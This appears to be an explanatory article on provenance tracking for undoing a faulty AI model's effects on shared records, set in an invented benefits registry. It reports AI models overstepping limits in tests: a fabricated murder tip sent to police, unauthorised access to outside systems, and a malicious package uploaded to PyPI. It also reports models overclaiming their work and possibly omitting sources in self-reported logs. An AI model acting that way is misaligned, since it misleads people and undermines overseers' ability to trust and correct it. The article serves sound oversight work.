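# Tracing an AI model's influence through shared records, and undoing it when the model proves faulty

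## What it means for a model's output to shape later records

Tracing an AI model's influence means finding which later records, decisions and actions depended on something the model wrote. AI models write flags, summaries, software code and completed forms into databases, and other automated systems read these entries and act on them. If a model proves faulty, or turns out to have pursued aims its developers did not intend, switching it off stops new entries but does not remove the old ones or undo what other systems did because of them. The overseer (whoever is responsible for the model, such as its developer, the agency that runs it or a regulator) then has to find those effects and decide which to reverse.

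A small case from 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Late on 18 July, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. The model had no information to give. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide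 Tip* (2026) notes that it left the name and contact fields empty, so the entry looked like an anonymous message from a witness.

Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it. Police say the company told them on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), while Anthropic's own report gives 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny. The police had not known about the tip until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. It had not reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it.

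An overseer has four separate questions to ask about such an entry: what the model wrote, who read it, what they did because of it, and what is left to undo. In the Philadelphia case, the model wrote one false tip, and Anthropic has published its text. No investigator read it, so nobody acted on it, and only the tip itself was left to undo. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair.

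It was also partly luck. ABC News points out that police officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so it is hard to credit any particular safeguard. If the tip had gone through, an analyst might have copied the street and the date into the case file. A detective might have requested camera footage because of that note and put a name on a list, and another system might have picked up the name. Deleting the tip would not undo any of this, and neither would the steps Anthropic took to prevent another one, which were to shut down the test process and add a validation step for future tests.

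For at least nine days, Anthropic knew that the tip was false, but the police, who held the record of it, did not know there was anything to look for, so neither could have answered all four questions alone.

### The terms

A shared registry is a store of records that several systems, often in different organisations, write to and read from. Examples include land registers, vaccination records and public indexes of software packages. The Philadelphia tip file is similar but much simpler, with many writers and one intended reader.

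Provenance is the recorded account of what produced a record and from which inputs. For the false tip, it would be that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the text from the contents of one web page during a test. Lineage is the chain of links that connects a record to its sources and to everything later made from it.

A forward trace starts from a record and finds everything downstream of it. An investigator looking for the causes of a bad decision traces backward instead. The overseer of a faulty model has to trace forward, which is usually harder. A system can log its inputs when it writes a record, but it cannot log readers that do not exist yet. So a forward trace succeeds only if each later system, in whichever organisation, logged its own inputs. If one did not, the trace stops there and misses everything further downstream.

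What a forward trace returns is a set of decisions under possible influence: each had access to the model's output, whether or not the output mattered. Actual influence is a stricter condition. It holds when the later decision would have been different without the model's output. The difference can be put in symbols. Let *D* be the rule that a system applies, *r* the model's output together with everything derived from it, and *x* the rest of the inputs. The decision is under possible influence if *D* had access to any part of *r*. It is under actual influence if

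*D*(*x*, *r*) ≠ *D*(*x*, ∅),

where ∅ means that *r* is absent. Checking the inequality means running the decision again without *r*, a method known as counterfactual replay.

Testing whether a model's output influenced a decision requires removing everything derived from that output as well as the output itself. For example, a rule might suspend a payment if it finds either a model's warning flag or a summary that mentions the warning. If an overseer removes only the flag, the summary still triggers the suspension, so the flag appears to have made no difference. Removing both lets the payment go through. An overseer who doesn't know that the summary came from the flag will remove only the flag and wrongly conclude that the model didn't cause the suspension. Overseers therefore need to trace lineage first, even if they care only about actual influence.

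If the lineage is complete, the trace includes every case the model could have influenced, so it gives an upper bound on the number it did influence. How far the true number falls below that bound has to be determined empirically, and mistakes in either direction harm people. Treating every possible case as an actual one means reopening sound decisions that people rely on, while waiting for proof in every case leaves wrong decisions in place longer.

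Influence is also different from justification. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review 71 works on tracing the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. They distinguish between what happened during an agent's run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. They observe that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. In ordinary administration, the reason given for a decision can also have no effect on the outcome. For example, a refusal letter may cite an applicant's doubtful address when her income would have ruled her out anyway. The reasons attached to decisions are therefore a poor guide to what a model changed.

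Wang and colleagues' scheme also includes a "candidate" link for cases where content could have flowed from a source to a claim, but no record states that the source supports or invalidates the claim. The link indicates only a possible contribution. This is close to possible influence as defined above, but narrower, because it concerns the flow of content within an agent's run. A registry needs links that continue from one run to the next and from one organisation to another.

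### An invented benefits registry

The Philadelphia tip involved one record, which had no readers. A hypothetical benefits registry illustrates the same questions at a more realistic scale.

The invented registry holds records on 1,000,000 people. Over 90 days, an AI model checks addresses and writes an "address mismatch" flag on 2,000 of the records, or 0.2 percent. During the same period, two automated systems read the registry, one to decide on benefit payments and the other to decide on licence renewals, and together they make 300,000 decisions. A language model also reads people's records, including any flags, and writes case summaries back into the registry, where the payments and renewals systems read them. Then the agency in charge finds that the flagging model is faulty and that some of the mismatches do not exist, but nobody yet knows which.

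The 2,000 flags are easy to list if the registry recorded which system wrote them. It is harder to identify which of the 300,000 decisions came after a flag. If decisions were spread evenly across the 1,000,000 people, there would be 0.3 per person, or about 600 for the 2,000 flagged people. If the model also raised its flags at an even rate, roughly half of those decisions would have come before the flag, leaving about 300. But decisions are very likely not spread evenly. People with an open claim attract more decisions than people without one, and they may also attract more address checks, so the true figure could be several times higher.

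Even a correct total would be of limited use, because the agency needs the list of names to know whom to write to, which payments to restore and which licences to reconsider.

The list grows while the fault goes unnoticed. The two systems make about 3,300 decisions a day, so if the agency took as long to notice the fault as Anthropic took to notice the tip, they would make about 240,000 decisions in the meantime. Most of these would be unaffected by any flag, but none would be marked as safe.

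The summaries allow a flag to affect a decision in two ways. The payments system may read the flag itself, or it may act on a sentence about an unconfirmed address that the language model wrote from the flag. In the second case, the text the payments system read may not contain the words "address mismatch".

### Why an activity log does not answer the questions

Most organisations that run a registry keep an activity log, a list of which system did what and when. The log may not show whether a model's output shaped later records. For one invented claimant, number 48,213, it might read as follows.

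| Day | System | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Flagging model | Wrote to record 48,213 |
| 20 | Summary model | Read record 48,213 |
| 20 | Summary model | Wrote to record 48,213 |
| 26 | Clerk | Wrote to record 48,213 |
| 31 | Payments | Read 5,000 records |
| 31 | Payments | Suspended payment to claimant 48,213 |
| 45 | Renewals | Read record 48,213 |
| 45 | Renewals | Renewed licence of claimant 48,213 |

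Every line of the log is accurate, but the log does not show whether the flag contributed to the payment's suspension. The payments system read 5,000 records in one batch, and no entry links the suspension to a particular field in a particular record. The system may have suspended the payment because of a closed bank account, regardless of the flag. Or the clerk may have removed the flag on day 26, after the claimant telephoned, but the system acted on the summary written on day 20, which still described the address as unconfirmed. In that case, an overseer who searched for decisions made while a flag was on the record would miss the suspension.

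Lineage would supply the missing part in a single line:

suspension of day 31 ← case summary of day 20 ← address flag of day 12

The order of events can narrow a search, but it cannot connect a record to a decision. One possible rule is to treat every decision that followed a flag on the same record as affected. For claimant 48,213, that rule includes the suspension, but it also includes the licence renewal, which went through even though the same doubtful summary was available. The rule also fails for any system that works from a copy of the registry, because the registry's log doesn't record what that system reads.

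Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. Observability, the practice of recording what happens inside running software, produces events, while provenance models the relations among them. Logs often feed provenance systems, but someone must design the logs to keep the links between events.

Searching logs after the fact is laborious even for a company that owns all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model read and wrote during a run. The scan left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.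 Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, about 2 percent of the total. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That thorough work bears on the overseer's first question, what the models did. A developer's transcripts hold little about what happens after a model's output leaves the developer's machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software. The transcript could capture the upload but not everyone who later installed the package. To find out who did, an overseer depends on records kept by other people.

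It is unclear how well current tools would serve such an overseer. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete chain of provenance, and few systems that report protecting their traces against tampering. They selected the works by following citations, so they may have missed some, and no independent second reader checked their ratings. Still, their findings suggest that the benefits agency could not simply buy a proven product once the fault came to light. It would also be late to start by then, because the payments, renewals and summary systems would all have needed to record their inputs from the first of the 90 days, when nobody had reason to doubt the flags.

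## Choosing what each provenance record says

An overseer can follow a flag through the summary, payments and renewals systems only if all three describe their inputs in compatible terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a vocabulary for this called PROV. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its concepts. Each system can keep provenance in its own format and translate it into PROV when another organisation needs to read it.

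### The W3C model

In PROV, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a web page. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. In the invented registry, the address flag is an entity, the check that produced it is an activity, and the model that raised the flag is an agent.

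An entity has fixed aspects, so a record that changes becomes a series of entities. Record 48,213 is one entity before the clerk's edit on day 26 and another after it. If the registry gives both the same identifier, nobody can tell later which text the payments system read.

Five relations connect entities, activities and agents. `used` links an activity to an entity it began to read, and `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it. `wasDerivedFrom` links an entity to an earlier one that shaped it, and `wasAttributedTo` assigns an entity to an agent. `wasInvalidatedBy` marks when an entity stops being available for use.

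The graph below shows one possible history of claimant 48,213, in which the clerk removed the flag on day 26 but the summary still mentioned it. It uses day numbers instead of full dates.

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasGeneratedBy(flag, address_check, day 12)` | The address check produced the flag |
| `wasAttributedTo(flag, flagging_model)` | The flagging model is responsible for the flag |
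| `used(summarising, flag, day 20)` | The summarising run read the flag |
| `wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarising, day 20)` | The summarising run produced the summary |
| `wasDerivedFrom(summary, flag)` | The flag shaped the summary |
| `wasInvalidatedBy(flag, clerk_edit, day 26)` | The clerk's edit ended the flag |
| `used(payment_decision, summary, day 31)` | The payment decision read the summary |
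| `wasGeneratedBy(suspension, payment_decision, day 31)` | The payment decision produced the suspension |
| `wasDerivedFrom(suspension, summary)` | The summary shaped the suspension |

Most statements list the later item first, so a forward trace follows them in reverse. It starts from the flag, finds every activity that used it, finds what those activities generated, then does the same for each result. Here it reaches the summary and then the suspension. The clerk's edit does not break the path, because the summarising run read the flag six days before the edit.

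The two derivation statements add a claim that the path formed by the other lines does not establish. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Derivation therefore requires more than use followed by generation. W3C does not specify what else it requires, so whoever writes a `wasDerivedFrom` statement is making a judgement. Use and generation show that influence was possible. A derivation statement is a stronger claim, but it may be untested, so an overseer cannot treat it as proof of actual influence.

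A chain of derivations also does not necessarily mean that the last item derives from the first. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) sets out which conclusions software may draw from PROV statements, and none of its rules makes derivation transitive. The summary of record 48,213 might contain one sentence about the address, which came from the flag, and another about a closed bank account. If the payments system reacted to the bank account, the suspension derives from the summary and the summary from the flag, but the flag did not contribute to the suspension.

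Recording each sentence as a separate entity would keep the two paths distinct. This is a choice of granularity, the size of the unit that lineage tracks, and PROV allows small units. An optional location attribute can identify a row, a column or a single cell, and a role attribute can describe the part an input played, such as the divisor in a division. W3C does not prescribe a format for locations, so two organisations that both record cells may still have to agree on one.

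How much work a single activity covers also affects what a trace returns. If the payments system records its day-31 batch of 5,000 records as one activity, every suspension in the batch is connected to all 5,000 records, and a trace from any one flag returns every suspension. If the system records each decision as its own activity, a suspension is connected only to the suspended person's record.

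PROV has no measure of how strongly one thing affected another. Its most general relation, `wasInfluencedBy`, follows from any of ten more specific ones, including mere use. An agency could add its own attribute for strength, but W3C assigns no meaning to such additions, so other organisations' software could not interpret it without a separate agreement.

Invalidation in PROV is awkward when a fault is discovered late, because it happens at one moment and every use of the entity has to come before then. If the agency learns on day 95 that a flag from day 12 was wrong from the start, it cannot backdate the invalidation to day 12 if another system used the flag on day 20. It has to date the invalidation to day 95 and record separately that the flag was never true. The same rule prevents the agency from recording that a system kept reading the flag after day 95, which an overseer would very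 much want to know. One solution is to treat the withdrawn flag as a new entity, much as W3C treats a traffic light that turns from green to red.

When several organisations write provenance, a reader also needs to know who wrote which part. PROV groups statements into bundles, and each bundle is also an entity with an author and a date. The registry's operator and the payments agency could each publish one. However, De Nies's rules apply to each bundle separately. If the operator recorded that a flag ended on day 26 and the payments agency recorded reading the same flag on day 31, both bundles could pass the check, and someone would notice the conflict only by comparing the two bundles.

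### Calculating which rows justify a result

PROV leaves derivation to judgement, but software can calculate it for many database queries. Suppose the payments system lists suspensions by running a fixed query on two tables, which include two more invented claimants.

| Row | Table | Claimant | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁ | Claims | 10,442 | Housing benefit |
| *c*₂ | Claims | 77,305 | Housing benefit |
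| *w*₁ | Warnings | 10,442 | Address mismatch |
| *w*₂ | Warnings | 10,442 | Bank account closed |
| *w*₃ | Warnings | 77,305 | Address mismatch |

The query matches claims to warnings by claimant number. For every claim with at least one warning, it returns the claimant number and the benefit from the Claims table. Both claimants are in the result.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares several ways to explain such a result. Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the query copied each value. Here it leads only to *c*₁ and *c*₂, because the query copied nothing from the Warnings table. It misses the address flags, although claimant 77,305 would not be on the list without one. It also depends on how the query is written. If the query had taken the claimant number from the Warnings table, the list would be the same but its where-provenance would differ.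 Where-provenance is more useful for tracing copied content, such as a wrong address that ends up on a letter.

Why-provenance lists sets of rows that are each enough to produce the result. Cheney and colleagues call these sets witnesses, and they credit both why-provenance and where-provenance to Buneman and colleagues. Claimant 10,442 has two witnesses, {*c*₁, *w*₁} and {*c*₁, *w*₂}, and claimant 77,305 has one, {*c*₂, *w*₃}. So only the first suspension has a justification that does not involve the address flag.

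Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, turn this into algebra, which also records how the rows combine and is therefore known as how-provenance. Each row gets a variable. When a query joins two rows, it multiplies their variables, and when two routes lead to the same result, it adds them. For the two suspensions this gives:

Claimant 10,442: *c*₁·*w*₁ + *c*₁·*w*₂

Claimant 77,305: *c*₂·*w*₃

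Zero stands for a row that is not in the table. To see what happens without the address flags, the agency sets *w*₁ and *w*₃ to 0 and every other variable to 1:

Claimant 10,442: 1·0 + 1·1 = 1

Claimant 77,305: 1·0 = 0

Claimant 10,442 stays on the list, and claimant 77,305 drops off. If the agency has stored the polynomials, it does not need to rerun the query.

The method is reliable because the two operations obey a few familiar laws, such as *a*·(*b* + *c*) = *a*·*b* + *a*·*c* and 0·*a* = 0. A set of values with two such operations is called a commutative semiring. Green and colleagues prove that, for any commutative semiring, evaluating the polynomial gives the same answer as running the query on rows that carried those values from the start.

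A list of contributing rows would not be enough to show which results survive when a row proves faulty. In one published example, two results both depend on rows *r* and *s*, but their provenance polynomials are 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. If *r* proves faulty, setting it to 0 reduces the first polynomial to 0, so that result disappears, and the second to 2*s*², so that result survives.

The polynomials can also handle uncertainty, which matters because the agency does not know which flags are false. Suppose it estimates that each address flag has a 0.6 probability of being right and treats the bank warning as certain. Multiplication in the polynomials then means "and", and addition means "or". The suspension of claimant 77,305 has a 0.6 probability of being justified, and the suspension of claimant 10,442 is certain to be justified, so the agency would do better to review claimant 77,305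 first.

The theory's inventors had a similar use in mind. In a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues listed trust conditions and the propagation of deletions as their interests. Cheney and colleagues describe how ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data among organisations with differently structured databases, uses the theory to filter updates by trust.

The theorem covers queries that filter rows, drop columns, match tables and merge results, and Green and colleagues extend the approach to recursive queries. The theorem does not cover rules that depend on the absence of a row. Suppose the renewals system renews a licence only when a person has no flag. Removing a false flag should then produce a renewal, but that renewal never took place, so no polynomial was stored for it. Correcting a flag raises a similar difficulty, because the corrected row had no variable when the query ran.

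### Why the guarantee stops at a language model

The algebra depends on knowing what each step of a query does with its inputs. A join needs both rows, while merging two lists needs a row from only one of them. A language model that summarises a case processes the flag, the bank details and the rest of its prompt together, and no comparable rule describes how it combines them into a sentence.

A polynomial can determine whether a row exists, but the overseer needs to know how the summary's text would have changed without the flag. If the summary's polynomial is *f*·*b*, where *f* is the flag and *b* is the bank record, setting *f* to 0 deletes the summary, even though the model would still have written a different one. If the polynomial is *f* + *b*, setting *f* to 0 wrongly keeps the whole summary, including its sentence about an unconfirmed address. Where-provenance does not help either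 when the model paraphrases the flag, because paraphrasing copies no value.

The gap is limited to the model's own step. If the payments system selects cases from the summaries with a fixed query, each summary is a row with its own variable, and the overseer can again use the algebra to find which suspensions depend on it. The overseer needs another method only for the link between flags and summaries, which concerns 2,000 people instead of 300,000 decisions. If the payments system is itself a language model, there is a second gap at its step.

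### Recording the model call

Software can record exactly what text went into the model's step and what came out, but it cannot calculate what happens inside. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to make these records. The team developed it at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories, for scientific work in which AI agents make some of the decisions.

In PROV-AGENT, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent. Each tool it runs is an activity, as is each call to a model. The model call uses a prompt and a description of the model, and generates a response. The description includes the model's provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The tool's activity links to the model call through `wasInformedBy`, PROV's relation for an activity that uses something another activity produced. The resulting decision is an entity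 that later tasks can use like any other data.

A programmer captures all this by adding a line above the tool's code and sending the prompt through a wrapper. The open-source software Flowcept then records the inputs and outputs. This is observed capture, in which software outside the model records the provenance, so the record does not depend on a model-generated description of what happened.

Souza and colleagues illustrate the design with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each layer of a part, a physics model predicts the effects of different control settings on the coming layers, and an analysis routine scores them. An agent then calls GPT-4o to choose a setting. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the researchers ran their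 example queries on an imitation of the real workflow.

One query starts from a faulty decision and traces backward to find the cause and forward to find the affected results. Another follows a decision through every later layer. Because each decision uses the one before it, a trace from layer 2 of a 1,000-layer print returns all 998 later decisions. The error's influence may have faded by layer 10, but the graph would not show this. The evaluation shows that the queries work but does not measure how well they separate decisions the error changed from those that merely came after it.

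The invented registry would benefit most from storing the prompts. Ordinary code assembles the prompt for each summary, so the agency can check whether the flag was in it. If neither the flag nor anything derived from it was in the prompt, and the model had no other way of reading them, the flag cannot have affected that summary. If either was in the prompt, the flag may or may not have affected the summary.

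### Influence and support

A stored prompt also does not show whether its contents were good grounds for the decision. In their survey, Wang and colleagues separate influence from support and represent the two differently. Execution provenance is a graph of every item and step in an agent's run and the relations among them. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph that keeps the links between evidence and claims, including how content passed from one to the other, but drops links that describe how the run unfolded. Runs that unfolded differently can have the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct a run from that view alone.

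Their scheme has nine relations, which differ in how an overseer can establish them.

| Relation | What it records | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step read an item | From a log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | From a log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | From a log if the store numbers its versions, otherwise by inference |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | By examining how the contents are related |
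| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | From a log if an event starts the step automatically, otherwise by replay |
| Depend-on | Something shaped how a step was carried out | By replay or a similar test |
| Support | Evidence justifies a claim or action | By judging the contents |
| Contradict | Two items conflict | By judging the contents |
| Invalidate | A record still exists but is no longer usable as evidence | By judging the contents, with knowledge of dates and of who had authority |

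After a fault, the agency needs to know which suspensions the flag caused (dependence) and what other evidence might justify keeping any of them (support).

Wang and colleagues also label each link as logged by software, inferred afterwards by a person or model, or declared by the agent. They consider declarations the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on one it never mentions. One of the PROV-AGENT queries looks in the model's response for the reasoning behind a printing decision. That reasoning is a declaration, so it has the same weakness even though Flowcept captured the response faithfully.

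No amount of logging can establish Depend-on. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend step-level logs for an agent that auditors must be able to check, and putting the rest of the budget into the ability to replay decisions and a consistent procedure for judging support. This advice needs some adjustment for a registry, because a log of the fields each decision read can reduce the number of decisions to replay. Such a log cannot prove dependence, but it can rule it out when the decision read neither the flag nor anything derived from it.

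The survey finds no benchmark for complete chains, few reports of protection against tampering, and few systems that record fine-grained provenance and also serve several purposes, such as debugging, audit and recovery. Seventeen of the 71 works in the survey are preprints that had not passed peer review. Many of these are in areas most relevant to a registry, such as observability and information-flow tracking.

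### What the registry should record

The models differ in the three respects that matter most after a fault.

| Model | Field-level detail | Strength of influence | Invalidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Possible with optional attributes | None | Ends the entity at one moment |
| Where-provenance | Yes, for copied values | None | None |
| Semiring polynomials | Usually whole rows | Whether the result survives without a row | Calculated by setting the row to 0 |
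| PROV-AGENT | Prompts, responses and data objects | None | Adds nothing to PROV |
| Wang and colleagues' scheme | Down to single parameters, claims or words | Whether a step depends on an item, if someone tests it | Marks a record that still exists as unusable |

None of them gives an agency a degree of influence for each decision. The polynomials come closest, but only for queries. PROV therefore makes sense as the common format, with elements borrowed from the others for what PROV doesn't cover.

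In the invented registry, each version of a field that a model writes would be an entity with its own identifier, and each payment or renewal decision would be a separate activity that lists the versions it read. Field-level records take more effort to keep than row-level ones. ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, a guide to tracking source cells in the PostgreSQL database, recommends turning on this tracking only when needed, because it adds work to every query. The agency could keep field-level records only for fields that models write and row-level records for everything else.

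For fixed queries, the payments system would store the provenance polynomial with the result. For model calls, it would store the prompt, the response and the model's version. It would also label each derivation statement with its origin, so that an overseer can tell a logged link from a guess.

A flag would also need a status that the agency can change without deleting the text. When the agency withdraws a flag, it would enter the date of withdrawal, the name of whoever withdrew it and the date from which the flag was false. The original entry would stay in place and keep its identifier, because a forward trace has to start from it.

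## Labelling model output when it enters the registry

Some facts about a flag, such as which version of the model produced it and what text the model read, exist only while the model is running. If nobody records them then, an overseer may be unable to recover them months later. The registry is a good place to require them, because it can reject any entry that lacks them.

### The fields

The table shows what the invented registry could demand for the flag on record 48,213.

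| Field | Invented value | Question it answers after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Address checker 1.3 | Did the faulty version write this entry? |
| Operator | The agency's data office | Who can stop the model and supply its logs? |
| Run identifier | Run 0012 | What else did the same run write? |
| Time | Day 12, 02:40 | Which decisions came late enough to have read it? |
| Hash of the inputs | 9f3c… | Is the stored input the one the model read? |
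| Human approval | None | Did a person check this entry? |

Recording the model's version narrows the search most. Suppose that only version 1.3 misreads addresses, and that version 1.4 gradually replaced it between day 26 and day 35. If the model raised its 2,000 flags at an even rate, version 1.3 produced about 667 of them. An agency that recorded the version on every flag has to recheck only those. If it recorded only the date, it can rule out the flags raised after day 35, but it can't tell which version produced the roughly 222 flags from the ten-day changeover. If it recorded neither, it has to recheck all 2,000.

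It is easy to lose track of which version of an AI system produced a result. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Dense BYOK*, compare an AI research assistant made by their company, K-Dense, with two commercial platforms. They did not record the version of their own software or of one of the platforms. The other platform shows no version number, and the setting they used does not name the underlying model, which may differ from one prompt to the next. If a release of any of these products later proved faulty, it would be hard to tell which of the study's 60 sets of results were affected.

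A model's name and version may also not be enough. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model from the agent, which is the model plus its instructions and the tools it may use. Two agencies can run identical models with different instructions and get different behaviour, so the version field should cover the instructions too, for example by including a hash of them.

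The operator field records whom the overseer should contact. The Philadelphia police had no such field for the false murder tip. A registry can fill in the field from the account that made the entry if each system has its own account. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6 percent for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a service. If the flagging and summary models shared a key, the connection would not show which of them had written an entry.

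The run identifier helps with faults unrelated to the model version. If the address check loaded an out-of-date list of streets on day 40, every flag from that run is suspect, even though the model was sound. Assuming an even rate of flags, that would be about 22.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, and changing one character of the data produces a different code. The hash of the inputs lets an overseer confirm that a stored prompt is the text the model read, but it cannot restore a prompt that nobody kept. A hash does not reliably hide the data it was computed from. Anyone can hash every address in a city and look for a match, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing personal data.

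The approval field should include the approver's name and, at least, what the approver saw and how many entries the approval covered. With only a name, a clerk who telephoned the claimant and a manager who approved 2,000 flags with one click would both appear simply as approvers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs, which record inputs, outputs and model versions, are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody properly exercised.

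### Who fills in the fields

The simplest design is self-reported capture, in which the model fills in its own label. This is least reliable when the overseer most needs it, because whatever made a faulty model do the work wrongly may also make it describe the work wrongly. A misaligned model might leave out a source to serve its aims. Even without such a motive, models overstate what they have done. In an earlier test of nine leading models on scientists' requests, Brueckner and colleagues found that overclaiming was the most common failure, occurring in 31.4 percent of the assessments by three AI judges.

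Kady, an AI assistant, keeps a notebook of its hypotheses and decisions. The application around it keeps a separate log of what Kady does, and Kady has no tool for writing to that log. Each action adds a line recording the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use and the files that the action read or wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each file.

It is harder to work out which files an action touched. If Kady uses a tool that names the file, the application can log it directly. If Kady runs a script, the application cannot track what the script does, so it compares the working folder before and after. It labels a link as observed if it detected the change and no other action could account for it, and as inferred if a neighbouring action might have caused the change. It labels a link as declared if the only evidence is the model's statement, and it never upgrades a declared link.

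The hashes also help identify outdated claims. If Kady describes a chart in the notebook and later redraws it, the description may no longer match, so the application detects the changed file and marks the citation as stale. A registry could do the same for summaries. When the clerk removed the flag on day 26, software could have marked the day 20 summary as stale because one of its inputs had changed.

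Brueckner and colleagues list the log's blind spots, several of which would matter in a registry:

- It does not record the versions of software libraries, the random seeds or the version of the application itself, so it shows what ran but not everything needed to run it again.
- It misses a file change that leaves both the size and the modification time the same.
- It can miss what a command wrote if the command finishes before the first survey of the folder is complete.
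- If Kady hands work to a specialist agent, and the specialist hands part of it to another, the log does not include the second handover.
- It does not yet cover work sent to rented cloud machines.
- It keeps only a shortened preview of tool inputs longer than 4 kilobytes, which many prompts would exceed.

The log's location is another weakness. It is a plain-text file in the project folder, and Kady can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher. Kady has no tool for editing the log, but this protects the log less than keeping it on a machine Kady cannot reach. The comparison with the other platforms does not help to judge the log either, because it scored the files each platform delivered, not the log.

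In the invented registry, no single system could fill in every field. The registry can record the time, the account and the exact text that arrived, but it does not receive the prompt. A gateway, a program that passes requests to the model and responses back, can record the prompt and the model version requested. The agency's staff system can record approvals. If an outside company runs the model, the agency still relies on that company's statement that it used the requested version.

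*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a general design along these lines to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Each participant keeps its own records, linked by shared identifiers. The services that an agent calls log the request as they received it, whatever the agent reports, so an auditor can compare their logs with the agent's account. For the registry, if the output that the gateway recorded leaving the model differed from the entry that the registry received, the auditor would know that something had changed it on the way.

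### Signatures and append-only logs

Observed capture protects a label from the model, but someone could still alter it afterwards. Emirdag (2026) points out in *SCITT AI Agent Execution* that an agent's operator can change the logs it controls. An agency facing claims for wrongly suspended payments would have a motive to do so.

A digital signature ties an entry to a key. The operator's software computes a hash of the entry and combines it with a private key, which only the operator should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the entry has changed. An entry signed by a thief, or by another system that shares the operator's key, still passes. Another IETF draft, for a log called AGTP-LOG, gives the signing key to the platform that runs the log so that an agent cannot forge its own records.

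Signatures do not reveal a missing entry. For that, an append-only log can chain its entries together. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the hash function, the log stores with each entry the value

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each value depends on the one before it, and therefore on the whole history. If someone deletes the flag from day 12 or changes its version from 1.3 to 1.4, every later value will be different.

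The agency could still recompute the entire chain after the change, and the new chain would be consistent. To prevent this, it has to give the latest value to an outsider at regular intervals. If a regulator holds the value from day 30, the agency cannot rewrite day 12 without the regulator noticing. The agency could still rewrite entries made since it last handed over a value, so the length of the interval determines how much history it could change.

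Checking one entry in a simple chain means recomputing everything after it, so many large logs use a tree instead. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those values in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. Proving that one decision is among 300,000 takes only about 19 hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of values and 19 levels are enough for about 524,000 entries (2¹⁹).

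An independent organisation can run such a log and issue a receipt for each entry. Kuehlewind and Birkholz call this a transparency log and combine it with attestation, which is evidence of which software made the record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation helps to establish that a record is authentic, and the receipt helps to establish that the record existed in that form when it was registered. They recommend using more than one log where a single operator might be compromised. Their design does not cover cases where a service refuses to record what happened or where all the operators collude.

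These checks do not show that the flag is correct. If version 1.3 flags a correct address as nonexistent, the operator's software still signs the flag, the log chains it, the regulator's copy matches, and the claimant loses her payment. A payments clerk who sees "verified" beside the flag may think someone has checked the address. The registry would do better to display "signed by the data office, not checked by a person".

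### Labels in use

Biology has one of the largest working examples in UniProt, a public protein database that researchers and other databases use. Its fourth release of 2024 held about 246 million records (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). Expert curators have evaluated the entries in one part, Swiss-Prot, while automated systems annotate the other, TrEMBL. When outside researchers submit information, a curator reviews it before UniProt displays it with an identifier for the contributor.

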